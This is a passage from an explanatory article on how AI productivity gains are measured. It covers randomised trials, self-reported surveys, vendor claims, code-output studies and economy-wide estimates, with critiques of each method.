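METR lists several options. Some, such as surveys and usage records, give up randomisation. Another keeps it but makes the trials shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay, since a developer who won't go without AI for months might agree to a week without it.

One difficulty is paying the programmers. The first trial took about 490 hours of their time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. If the 800 tasks in the second trial also took two hours each, they would have cost $240,000 at that rate, compared with $80,000 at the new rate of $50 an hour. These sums are small for a question of this importance, but the pay would have to keep rising as agents improve. Including long tasks is harder, because a job that takes 20 hours by hand barely fits into a week alongside other work. A short trial would therefore tend to leave out the long tasks, on which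 developers expect agents to save the most time.

### Giving everyone the same task

If researchers assign the tasks, developers can't hold any back. Google ran a trial like this in 2024 with 96 of its engineers, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, and the researchers warned that its estimate of about 21% might not apply outside their lab study or to other tools. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects more generally that researchers can't tell from assigned tasks whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. Developers are also unfamiliar with the code in assigned tasks, and the first trial found that AI helps most with unfamiliar code.

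Long tasks are expensive in these experiments too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

A fixed task doesn't solve the problem of refusal, because half of the participants still have to work without AI. METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this by giving AI to everyone. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of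 1.8 times (8 / 4.4). Because the experiment counted only active human time, nobody had to decide how to record the hours when the agent worked alone.

However, the experiment doesn't compare either model with working unaided. It measures how much better one model is than another for this job, so it could show rapid progress between models without showing whether the first was worth using. If later trials each compare a new model with the one before, researchers could in principle multiply the improvement factors together. To estimate the gain over working unaided, they would also need a trial that includes work without AI, and all the trials would have to use similar tasks.

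The factor also depends on the task. Speeding up a script probably suits agents unusually well, because it gives them a clear score they can test repeatedly. By contrast, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* reports that models with higher scores did not get more done in developers' real work. METR describes its experiment as a pilot.

Other experiments have measured developers' understanding, which completion time doesn't capture. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it to get explanations rather than to hand over the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise found that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding. Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may lose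 some of their ability to work without it. Their no-AI tasks would then take longer, so future trials would measure a larger speedup even if the tools stayed the same.

### Randomising people

The last option is to randomly assign people to use AI for all their work or for none of it. Participants then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, and researchers can count each person's whole output, including work done while several agents run and tasks that exist only because of AI. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half of the participants would have to give up AI completely. The design also needs far more people because differences between developers become noise, whereas randomising tasks lets METR compare each developer mostly with themselves.

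Suppose developers' output varies with a standard deviation of 50% of the average, and AI raises it by 20%. A trial would need about 200 people, 100 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. That is several times as many as METR's 57. Fewer people would be needed if the trial had records of what each person produced beforehand.

One large trial of this kind now exists, though it studied researchers rather than software developers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited quantitative social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents, randomly gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code from March 2026, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so the extra projects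 may still lead to extra papers. They may also be projects that were worth starting only because an agent reduced the work involved.

Recruiting people who don't use agents makes refusal much less of a problem, since the control group gives up nothing it already has. But the trial then measures the effect on late adopters and leaves out the people who wanted agents most and may gain most from them. Anthropic followed about 250 researchers who already used agents, and they produced more than non-users, but a selection effect may explain the gap.

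The control group also used AI. Among those with free access, 42% used AI for analysis and 34% for data cleaning, compared with 35% and 25% of the control group. The trial therefore compares people who used AI somewhat more with people who used it somewhat less, and the 14% is the effect of offering Claude Code to people who could get similar help elsewhere. Between March and October 2026, regular use of coding agents among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed rose from 20% to 40%. If that continues, researchers will have fewer non-users to recruit for the next trial and will find it harder to keep the control group from using coding agents too.

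## How reliable are workers' and companies' own reports of gains?

Researchers can ask people what difference AI makes even when few will give it up for a trial, and many of the figures companies advertise come from such surveys. But the answers are only impressions, and the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

### Asking about speed and asking about value

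Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

The speed question concerned only how long tasks take. For value, METR told respondents to think of whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and asked about it in three ways:

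- how many months it would have taken them, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

METR illustrates the difference between speed and value with an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. The academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even if AI didn't help with the rest of the week's work and hardly anyone wants the website. Because one such task is enough to produce a very high answer about speed, METR was surprised that the gap between the speed and value answers wasn't wider. Some respondents may have been thinking about speed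 when they answered the value questions, which METR believes is common.

When METR asked one of the value questions about different dates, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The recalled figure is close to what programmers in the early-2025 trial wrongly believed at the time, that AI made them about 1.25 times as fast. The survey covered different people and a wider range of work, so 1.3 could still be right for them. But the match is not evidence that it is right, because respondents who made the same mistake as the programmers would have given a similar number. METR wants to question the same people again and compare their forecasts with their later reports, which would show whether their beliefs are stable but not whether they are true.

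### Checking the answers

Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it. METR found a sizeable discrepancy between these answers. It also expected the number of copies of a worker needed to do the job to exceed the number of months, because people sharing a job lose time coordinating, but the answers didn't clearly show this. The correlations between the value measures were moderate. The median gain can move from 40% to 100% depending on how the question is worded, so it is a rough guide at best.

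Some answers were impossible, such as working time that added up to 150% or more, or longer experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind. METR gave each respondent points for these and other warning signs. About two thirds of respondents had at least one, and METR removed the 10 of the original 359 who scored worst. Most results hardly depend on how strict the filter is, but the threefold gain in speed does.

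Consistent answers can still be wrong, so METR looked closely at the seven respondents who had given at least two value answers of 10 times or more, and confirmed none of their claims. It could see public work from two, and is confident both overstated their gains. Two others described achievements that METR doubted agents could manage. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR would call that a gain in quantity rather than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. The review was informal, the reviewers already suspected exaggeration, and extreme answers are the most likely to contain errors, so the result doesn't imply that the median of up to 2 times is equally inflated. METR considers averages of that size plausible, but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought for longer.

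METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards this explanation. Or they may have corrected too far, or done work that suits AI less well. If the first explanation is right, reading about overestimation changes what people report, and most survey respondents haven't read about it.

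The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. METR recruited them through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who finished the long questionnaire probably had stronger views about AI than those who ignored the email, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. About 70% of respondents were paid, $200 on average, which may have drawn in some people with less interest in the subject.

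### Anthropic's staff

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. The questionnaire had them choose a range for how much more they got done in the same time, so it measured output rather than value. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as with no AI. This time the question specified the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That wording should exclude work they would not have done without AI, although some respondents may still have counted it.

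Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which every technical employee somehow did four hours of work in each hour. The post's author would "radically shorten" their timelines for AI progress if that were true.

This reading is hard to believe. By Kwa's rule of thumb, a true fourfold gain for researchers would make progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. But the company itself, as quoted by Kwa, assessed AI's effect on its overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling.

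The poll of Anthropic's employees can also be compared with the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's engineers merged 5.8 times as much code per person in the first quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, that makes a researcher √5.8, or 2.4, times as productive. To reach the poll's figure of 4, AI would also have to make everything else researchers do about 2.8 times as fast, including meetings, reading and deciding what to try next. Part of the gap could come from the baseline, because employees already had chatbots in 2024 and the poll asked them to imagine having no AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. Respondents were also rating a product that their employer makes.

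### Customers whose usage Anthropic could see

Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, covers far more people. The company invited a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to records of up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. Among about 9,700 respondents, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality.

Those percentages count people who noticed any gain, so if everyone noticed saving one minute a week, 100% would report a gain in speed. The sample also leans towards people for whom Claude works. To reduce noise, Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which removed most of the people who had tried Claude and given up on it. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic says the survey doesn't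 represent the general population.

When survey answers were linked to usage records, respondents who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more likely to say that AI had raised the market value of their skills. They were no more or less likely to say that they were learning more. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills while believing they are gaining them, so these answers don't rule out harm to their abilities. The records can't confirm the reported gains in speed either, because they contain no sessions in which the same person did the same work without Claude.

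About 27% of the survey's respondents said that Claude had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. This figure is easier to trust, because respondents who used to buy the service can check the saving against an old invoice.

### Why people misjudge their own work without AI

When workers are asked "how much faster does AI make you?", they choose which tasks to consider. METR guesses that people who answered Anthropic's staff surveys thought about the tasks they do now, which overstates the gain if they have moved towards quick, less valuable work. People probably also remember spectacular cases better than ordinary ones.

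Even people who consider the right tasks can easily combine the speedups wrongly. Suppose four tasks take an hour each by hand, and AI cuts one of them to six minutes and leaves the others unchanged. Averaging the four speedups gives (10 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3.25, but total time has fallen only from 4 hours to 3.1, a speedup of 1.29. Hardly anyone filling in a questionnaire will work out the change in total time.

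People also mistake effort for time. Suppose a bug takes 50 minutes of hard concentration to fix by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends 5 minutes describing it, 25 minutes waiting, and 30 minutes reading and correcting the result. The job now takes 10 minutes longer, but only 35 minutes of it require attention, and the hardest part is gone. Several programmers in the early-2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort, and someone who feels less tired at the end of the day may reasonably conclude that the work went faster.

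The waiting is easy to forget because nothing happens during it. If the programmer answered email for those 25 minutes, the agent took up 35 minutes of their time and saved them 15, but if they watched the screen, it took up 60 minutes and they lost 10.

METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers about employees' value than the employees can. That would help with some of these errors, since a manager sees the finished work but not how tiring it was. But a manager who chose to buy the tool has a reason to think well of it.

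### Microsoft's advertisements for Copilot

The National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry set up in 1971 to review advertisements, has ruled on whether self-reported gains can support a public claim. The decision, *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), came from a routine inquiry that the division opened itself. Its rulings are recommendations that companies agree to follow.

Microsoft's website claimed that 67% of users "say they are more productive" at 6 weeks, 70% at 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks. The evidence was a study in which 885 business users of Copilot rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a five-point scale. Microsoft argued that people must perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. Reviewers of the claim replied that the study showed only a perception of productivity, and that people might answer favourably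 because they know Copilot is meant to make them productive. They also held that the word "say" didn't make the claim acceptable, because the exact percentages and time periods make it look like an objective finding. They recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

The 67% and 75% figures also appear to come from different people, the first group with three to six weeks' experience of Copilot and the second with more than ten. Employees who found Copilot useless in week four had probably stopped using it by week eleven, so the percentage could rise even if nobody's opinion changed.

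During the inquiry, Microsoft told the reviewers that it had already removed five other claims in the ordinary course of business, including that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster, and that companies could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years. The reviewers didn't examine these claims, so their decision isn't evidence that the claims were false. One of the five, "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours", doesn't show how much time each person saved because it leaves out the number of users. It could be half an hour each for 840 people or five minutes each for 5,040.

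Microsoft did better with its claims about what Copilot can do. It had adequate support for certain of them, according to *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), a press release from the division's parent organisation, BBB National Programs. A demonstration can show that Copilot summarises a long document, but not that it shortens anyone's working day. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its wording but said it would follow the recommendations.

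### Forty to sixty minutes a day

The best-known self-reported gain published by a vendor is probably in OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, and users of its business product said AI saved them an average of 40 to 60 minutes per active day.

OpenAI reports the time saved per active day, but the summary at the front of its report leaves out the word "active." If an active day is one on which the person uses ChatGPT, someone who saves 50 minutes on each of two days a week saves 100 minutes a week. A reader of the summary who multiplies 50 minutes by five working days gets 250 minutes. By comparison, Korean workers in the survey on AI and leisure reported cutting their working time by 3.8%, or about 18 minutes of an eight-hour day.

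OpenAI describes no comparison group and no measure of the quality of the work, and it doesn't say whether workers subtracted the time they spent checking answers. It does match the survey to usage records, and people who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits (OpenAI's unit of usage) as those who reported saving nothing. OpenAI concludes that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use". That may be true, but people whose work suits ChatGPT will both use it more and save more time, so others might not save as much by using it more.

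The company examples in the same report show why a comparison group matters. The retailer Lowe's reports that online customers who use its AI adviser are more than twice as likely to buy, but customers who ask for advice were probably closer to buying already. The job site Indeed ran experiments in which adding AI-written explanations to its invitations to apply led people to start 20% more applications than its usual matching did. Indeed's much smaller figure is far more believable because it comes from a controlled comparison.

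### The 95% of pilots that failed

Claims that AI has failed deserve the same scrutiny. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that research from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had found that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots led to rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profits. The claim that "95% of AI pilots fail" then spread around the world.

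Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later compared the headline with the report. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into custom AI tools for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use. The 80% that never ran a pilot don't count as failures, and about a quarter of those that did run one succeeded (5 / 20).

The report defined success as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, but didn't define "marked" or "sustained". A tool that broke even, or that would pay off in its second year, counted as a failure. So did a pilot that stopped because staff were unwilling to adopt a new tool, which was the main obstacle companies named. The definition also left out general chatbots, although employees at more than 90% of the companies used them regularly for work.

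The sample was small. Fortune mentioned 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report. The 5% seems to rest on the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. The corrected success rate of a quarter is even less certain, because it would rest on three successes among about ten pilots, with an interval of roughly 7% to 65%. That is too wide to make "25% succeed" a reliable replacement for "95% fail". Wiblin concludes that the study is too weak to support any conclusion about AI in either direction.

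Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, quoted in LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025), noted that the headline figure appears in one sentence with no detail on how the researchers reached it. According to Wiblin, journalists couldn't easily check the figure because anyone who wanted the report had to request it through an online form. Wiblin also points out that all four researchers work on AI agents or the frameworks behind them, and that the report recommends such frameworks, including NANDA, as a remedy for the failures it describes. Agent vendors can benefit commercially from reports that companies' existing AI is failing.

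A company whose staff are each more productive can earn more, but only if they spend the time they save on work that customers pay for, and they spend much of it on other things. The researchers set aside chatbots because these mainly raise individual productivity rather than profits. Wiblin goes too far in replying that higher individual productivity should allow a company to earn more.

### What a claim should state

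A reader can't judge a claim about productivity, favourable or not, without knowing at least five things.

- **The comparison.** What did the researchers compare the AI users with? The answer might be a group chosen by lottery, the same people a year earlier, or the users' own guesses about life without AI.
- **The mix of tasks.** Did people do the work they would have done anyway, or work they chose because they had the tool? The claim should also state how much of the job those tasks make up, and which version of the tool people used.
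- **The quality of the work.** Someone other than the user should have judged it, preferably without knowing who had used AI.
- **The time spent checking.** This includes instructing the agent, waiting for it when the user could do nothing else, and repairing its mistakes, whoever repairs them.
- **Who paid.** Researchers who sell the tool, or a rival remedy, can still be right, but readers need to know where to look hardest.

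For the wholesale company's weekly sales report, an adequate claim might read: "From March to May 2026 we offered an agent to 100 of 200 analysts, chosen at random. Those 100, including the ones who never opened the agent, spent on average 70 minutes less per week on the sales report than the other 100, counting the time spent instructing, checking and correcting the agent. The report normally takes a tenth of their week. Managers who didn't know which analysts had the agent found errors in 6% of reports from each group. The agent's vendor paid for the study." This claim is less striking than "four times faster", and it still leaves out what the analysts did with the 70 minutes.

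## Do the gains appear in software output, company results and national statistics?

Researchers who can't run an experiment and don't trust self-reports can use existing records, such as merged code, workers' pay or GDP. If agents save people a lot of time and they use it well, these figures should rise. The number of code changes responds within weeks but measures value very indirectly. GDP is a much more direct measure, but it responds slowly and many other things affect it.

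### Comparing changes with changes

Suppose a software company gives its programmers an agent, and the pull requests they merge rise from 100 a month to 150. A before-and-after comparison gives a gain of 50%. But over the same months, merged pull requests at a similar company without the agent rose from 80 to 100 a month, or 25%, perhaps because both companies were preparing for a busy season. Without the agent, the first company's total would presumably also have grown 25%, to 125, so the agent's effect is an increase of 20% (150/125 = 1.2).

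The Danish study uses this method, called difference-in-differences. Researchers can't directly test whether the two companies would otherwise have grown at the same rate, but they can check whether the companies grew at similar rates beforehand.

Companies adopt tools at different times, which can hide a tool's effect. Suppose an agent raises a team's output by a further 10% in each month of use, and team A starts in January and team B in March. In March, both teams' output rises by 10%, so a researcher who uses A as the comparison for B finds no effect. Newer methods avoid this by using only teams that haven't yet adopted the tool to predict what would have happened without it.

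### More code, at least for a while

In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, studied the effect of the agent in the code editor Cursor. LeadDev reports that 24 organisations using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests once the agent became the default, compared with eight similar companies that didn't use Cursor. The share of merged changes undone soon afterwards did not rise significantly. Because the comparison group had only eight companies, a bad quarter at one of them could change the result considerably.

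Sarkar's 2026 follow-up covers 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, a post on Cursor's own website, Melas-Kyriazi reports that better models led developers to use more AI. This is evidence about demand for AI, which can rise without output rising.

The gains look much less durable in open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that never added one. Each adopter was matched with projects in the same programming language that, based on recent activity, seemed about equally likely to adopt Cursor. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted and made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes). In the second month, the gain in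 commits fell to about 14%, and after that the researchers could detect no gain in either measure.

Code quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. The team also used a model that controls more closely for each project's growth, and estimated that Cursor increased complexity by 9%. Complex code slows later work, but the team estimates that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain, so complexity can't fully explain why the gain faded. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped. The configuration file shows only that somebody set Cursor up, so it can't confirm this.

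Part of the first-month surge may have nothing to do with Cursor, because people tend to set up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by looking at developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, and GitHub Pro, a paid account with no AI features. Developers' commits were 413% above normal the week after they adopted Docker and 137% above normal the week after they adopted GitHub Pro. Most of the jump was gone within about five weeks, leaving 23% for Docker and no lasting effect for GitHub Pro. We should therefore expect a brief surge with almost any new tool, and only a gain that remains months later is much evidence of an effect.

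By that standard, the agents of 2026 do better. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where staff could use Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent. For engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026, they used data on colleagues who never used the tools to predict how many pull requests the engineers would have merged without them. The actual number was 24% higher (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%) over almost four months. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. As a check, they applied the same method to a date in October 2025 when nothing had happened and found a change of about −1%, close to the expected zero.

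These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a more independent agent. They also chose to use it in its first week, so they may have been keener than others or about to start a busy project. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, as they acknowledge.

When each engineer's weeks are compared with one another, engineers merged 50% more in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks with none. I put less weight on this number than on the 24%, because an engineer who is on holiday or in meetings all week uses the agent on zero days and merges nothing.

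The longest record, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

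The researchers attribute much less than that to each developer's own use of AI. Output also rose across the company for other reasons, so they compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, and put the gain at 46%. Two stricter methods, which use only people who hadn't yet adopted AI as the comparison, gave 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to causes other than AI. The true figure could be well above or below 46%.

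The gain was also larger in code projects started since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be due to chance). The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46, it added about 14 of the 44.3, at roughly $61 each. For a developer who costs the company $15,000 a month, each pull request cost about $700 before AI. The agent is therefore cheap if the extra pull requests are worth about as much as the old ones and take little time to review.

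Reviewing the pull requests took a lot of time. Each reviewer handled twice as many as before, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over the reviews that people no longer did. People reverted no more changes than before, but a company that checks less may notice fewer mistakes.

### From lines of code to software that people use

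Demirer's team used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure the gains from code through to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised agents" work alongside the developer, and "independent agents" work on a task separately and return a result.

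| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

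Someone who writes 17 times as much code releases new versions only 1.3 times as often. Demirer's team attributes this to bottlenecks before release, where people still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. Agents had sped up these steps much less. The team estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between incoming code and the human work done on it, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human work.

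The last column adds up estimates from three groups of adopters, so it doesn't describe anyone the researchers observed using all three kinds of tool. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that ships every month may keep that schedule and put twice as much into each version. The 20% gain for supervised agents comes almost entirely from Claude Code users, with gains near zero for the other two supervised agents. The true rise in finished software could be larger or smaller than 30%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the rise in code.

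The team then looked at whether people use the extra software. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared much faster on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster on Google Play. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the marketplaces studied, and a growing share of them have almost no users. Many of these are presumably like the recipe app, which was worth making only because an agent made it quick. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use and improvements to existing apps, which may account for much of the value.

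Counts of code are a poor measure of value. A programmer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones improves the program but lowers the count. Counts also include the wordier code and low-value changes that agents encourage, and leave out the reviewer's time and later maintenance. A target for pull requests also gives people a reason to split their work into more of them. At the company with such a target, He's team checked for this and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. They note that this is evidence against gaming but doesn't show what the code was worth.

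Companies' statements about how much of their code AI writes are even weaker evidence of productivity gains. *Vibe Coding* quotes Google's chief executive as saying in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, and classes such figures as measures of adoption. The figure could reach 100% even if engineers shipped the same products at the same speed.

Even counts of pull requests may soon be hard to get. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, and some projects have stopped accepting them. The company behind the code editor Zed turned them off for one of its products, where developers now review and merge changes inside their conversations with agents. By mid-September, 33 people had made 570 changes there, and a study that counts pull requests would miss all of these.

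### Companies and their workers

Outside software, few companies keep such detailed records of what their staff produce, so researchers look at pay, hours and sales. The most careful study of pay and hours is by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark. In a 2025 version, they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to government records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Two years after chatbots arrived, the researchers detected no effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

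The pay and hours records couldn't have shown a gain of this size, so the result doesn't prove that the tools do nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' gains reached their pay. Even at 7%, a 3% gain would raise pay by about 0.2%, far below the 1% the study could detect. Recorded hours also don't change if someone finishes early and stays at their desk. The result is better evidence that chatbots had not yet replaced workers or changed their bargaining position than it is evidence about productivity. It also covers 2023 and 2024, when few people had agents.

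Executives see more of their company's results, but they have to judge how much AI contributed. For *Firm Data on AI* (early 2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% of all firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

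When an executive reports no effect, the effect may be too small to notice. If AI saves a tenth of the staff 3% of their time, the company gains 0.3%, which a chief executive could not distinguish from the effects of price changes and lost customers. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so they may know little about what it can do. Still, they would probably have noticed the twofold and fourfold gains that some technical workers report if such gains were common across the company.

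*AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more favourable results. It estimates that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, with no loss of jobs, and that medium-sized and large firms gained most. The study used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Productive firms tend to adopt new technology first, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would overstate AI's effect. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms.

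That method works only if AI is the sole link between the American firms' adoption and European productivity. Industries where American firms adopted AI early may also have had more data, better software or faster-growing markets in both places. The 4% is plausible, and it fits the executives' answers better than it first seems, since most of them wouldn't notice 4% spread over several years. The estimate covers AI of all kinds, and no study has yet isolated the effect of agents on sales or profits across a large sample of companies.

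### From one task to the whole economy

Economists who can't detect AI's effect in national statistics can estimate how large it should be, usually with Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small improvement in one activity raises total output by the size of the improvement multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If invoicing accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% more efficient, total output rises by 0.1%.

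The theorem is exact only for small improvements, and Anthropic applied it to a speedup of five times. One way to do this is to treat the speedup as about 162 small steps of 1% each, because multiplying by 1.01 that many times gives 5. If the work takes up 11% of the economy at every step, each step adds 0.11%, and 162 of them add about 18%. The logarithm is a shortcut for the same sum:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.18

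In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for ten years. Productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so the estimate implies that AI could double the rate.

To calculate the total gain, Anthropic had Claude estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic weighted each occupation by its share of total wages and assumed no gain on any task that didn't appear in its sample of chats. Software developers account for 19% of the total gain, and general managers for about 6%. Restaurants, construction and health care add little because few of their tasks appear in the chats.

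The calculation also assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years, that the models never improve, and that Claude's time estimates hold for every instance of a task. Anthropic presents the result as an exercise, not a forecast. Better models would raise it. METR objects that the fivefold speedup applies to the requests people choose to bring to Claude, not to all the work in a category. Correcting for this would lower the result, possibly by a lot.

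The assumption that the work's share stays at 11% is the same as assuming an elasticity of substitution of one. If people can't easily replace slow work with fast work, the share shrinks as the work speeds up, and later improvements count for less. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster but still has to drive to every house. Putting the same 11% and fivefold speedup into the elasticity formula gives these results:

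| Elasticity of substitution | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 19% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 44% | 3.7% |

The row for 1 shows 19% because the gains compound. Even with no substitution, half of the annual gain remains, because the work still takes a fifth of the time it did. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues also varied the elasticity, alongside the correction for Claude's failures that lowered the forecast to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. A low elasticity and a realistic failure rate together would leave perhaps 0.6 points a year.

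The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and reached a far lower figure. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to use on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. For the savings on those tasks, he averaged two early results, 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and 14% from customer support. After allowing for costs other than labour, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic's estimate for the same measure is about 1.1% a year, which is 16 times as fast.

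Anthropic's estimate of the share of work affected is 2.4 times Acemoglu's, and its estimate of the saving on each task is about seven times as large. So they disagree mostly about how much time AI saves on a task, which the earlier experiments and usage records tried to measure. Acemoglu's inputs describe the chatbots of 2023 and are too low for the tools people use now. Anthropic's inputs come from a model's guesses about chats that users chose to start, and are probably too high.

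### What the productivity figures can show

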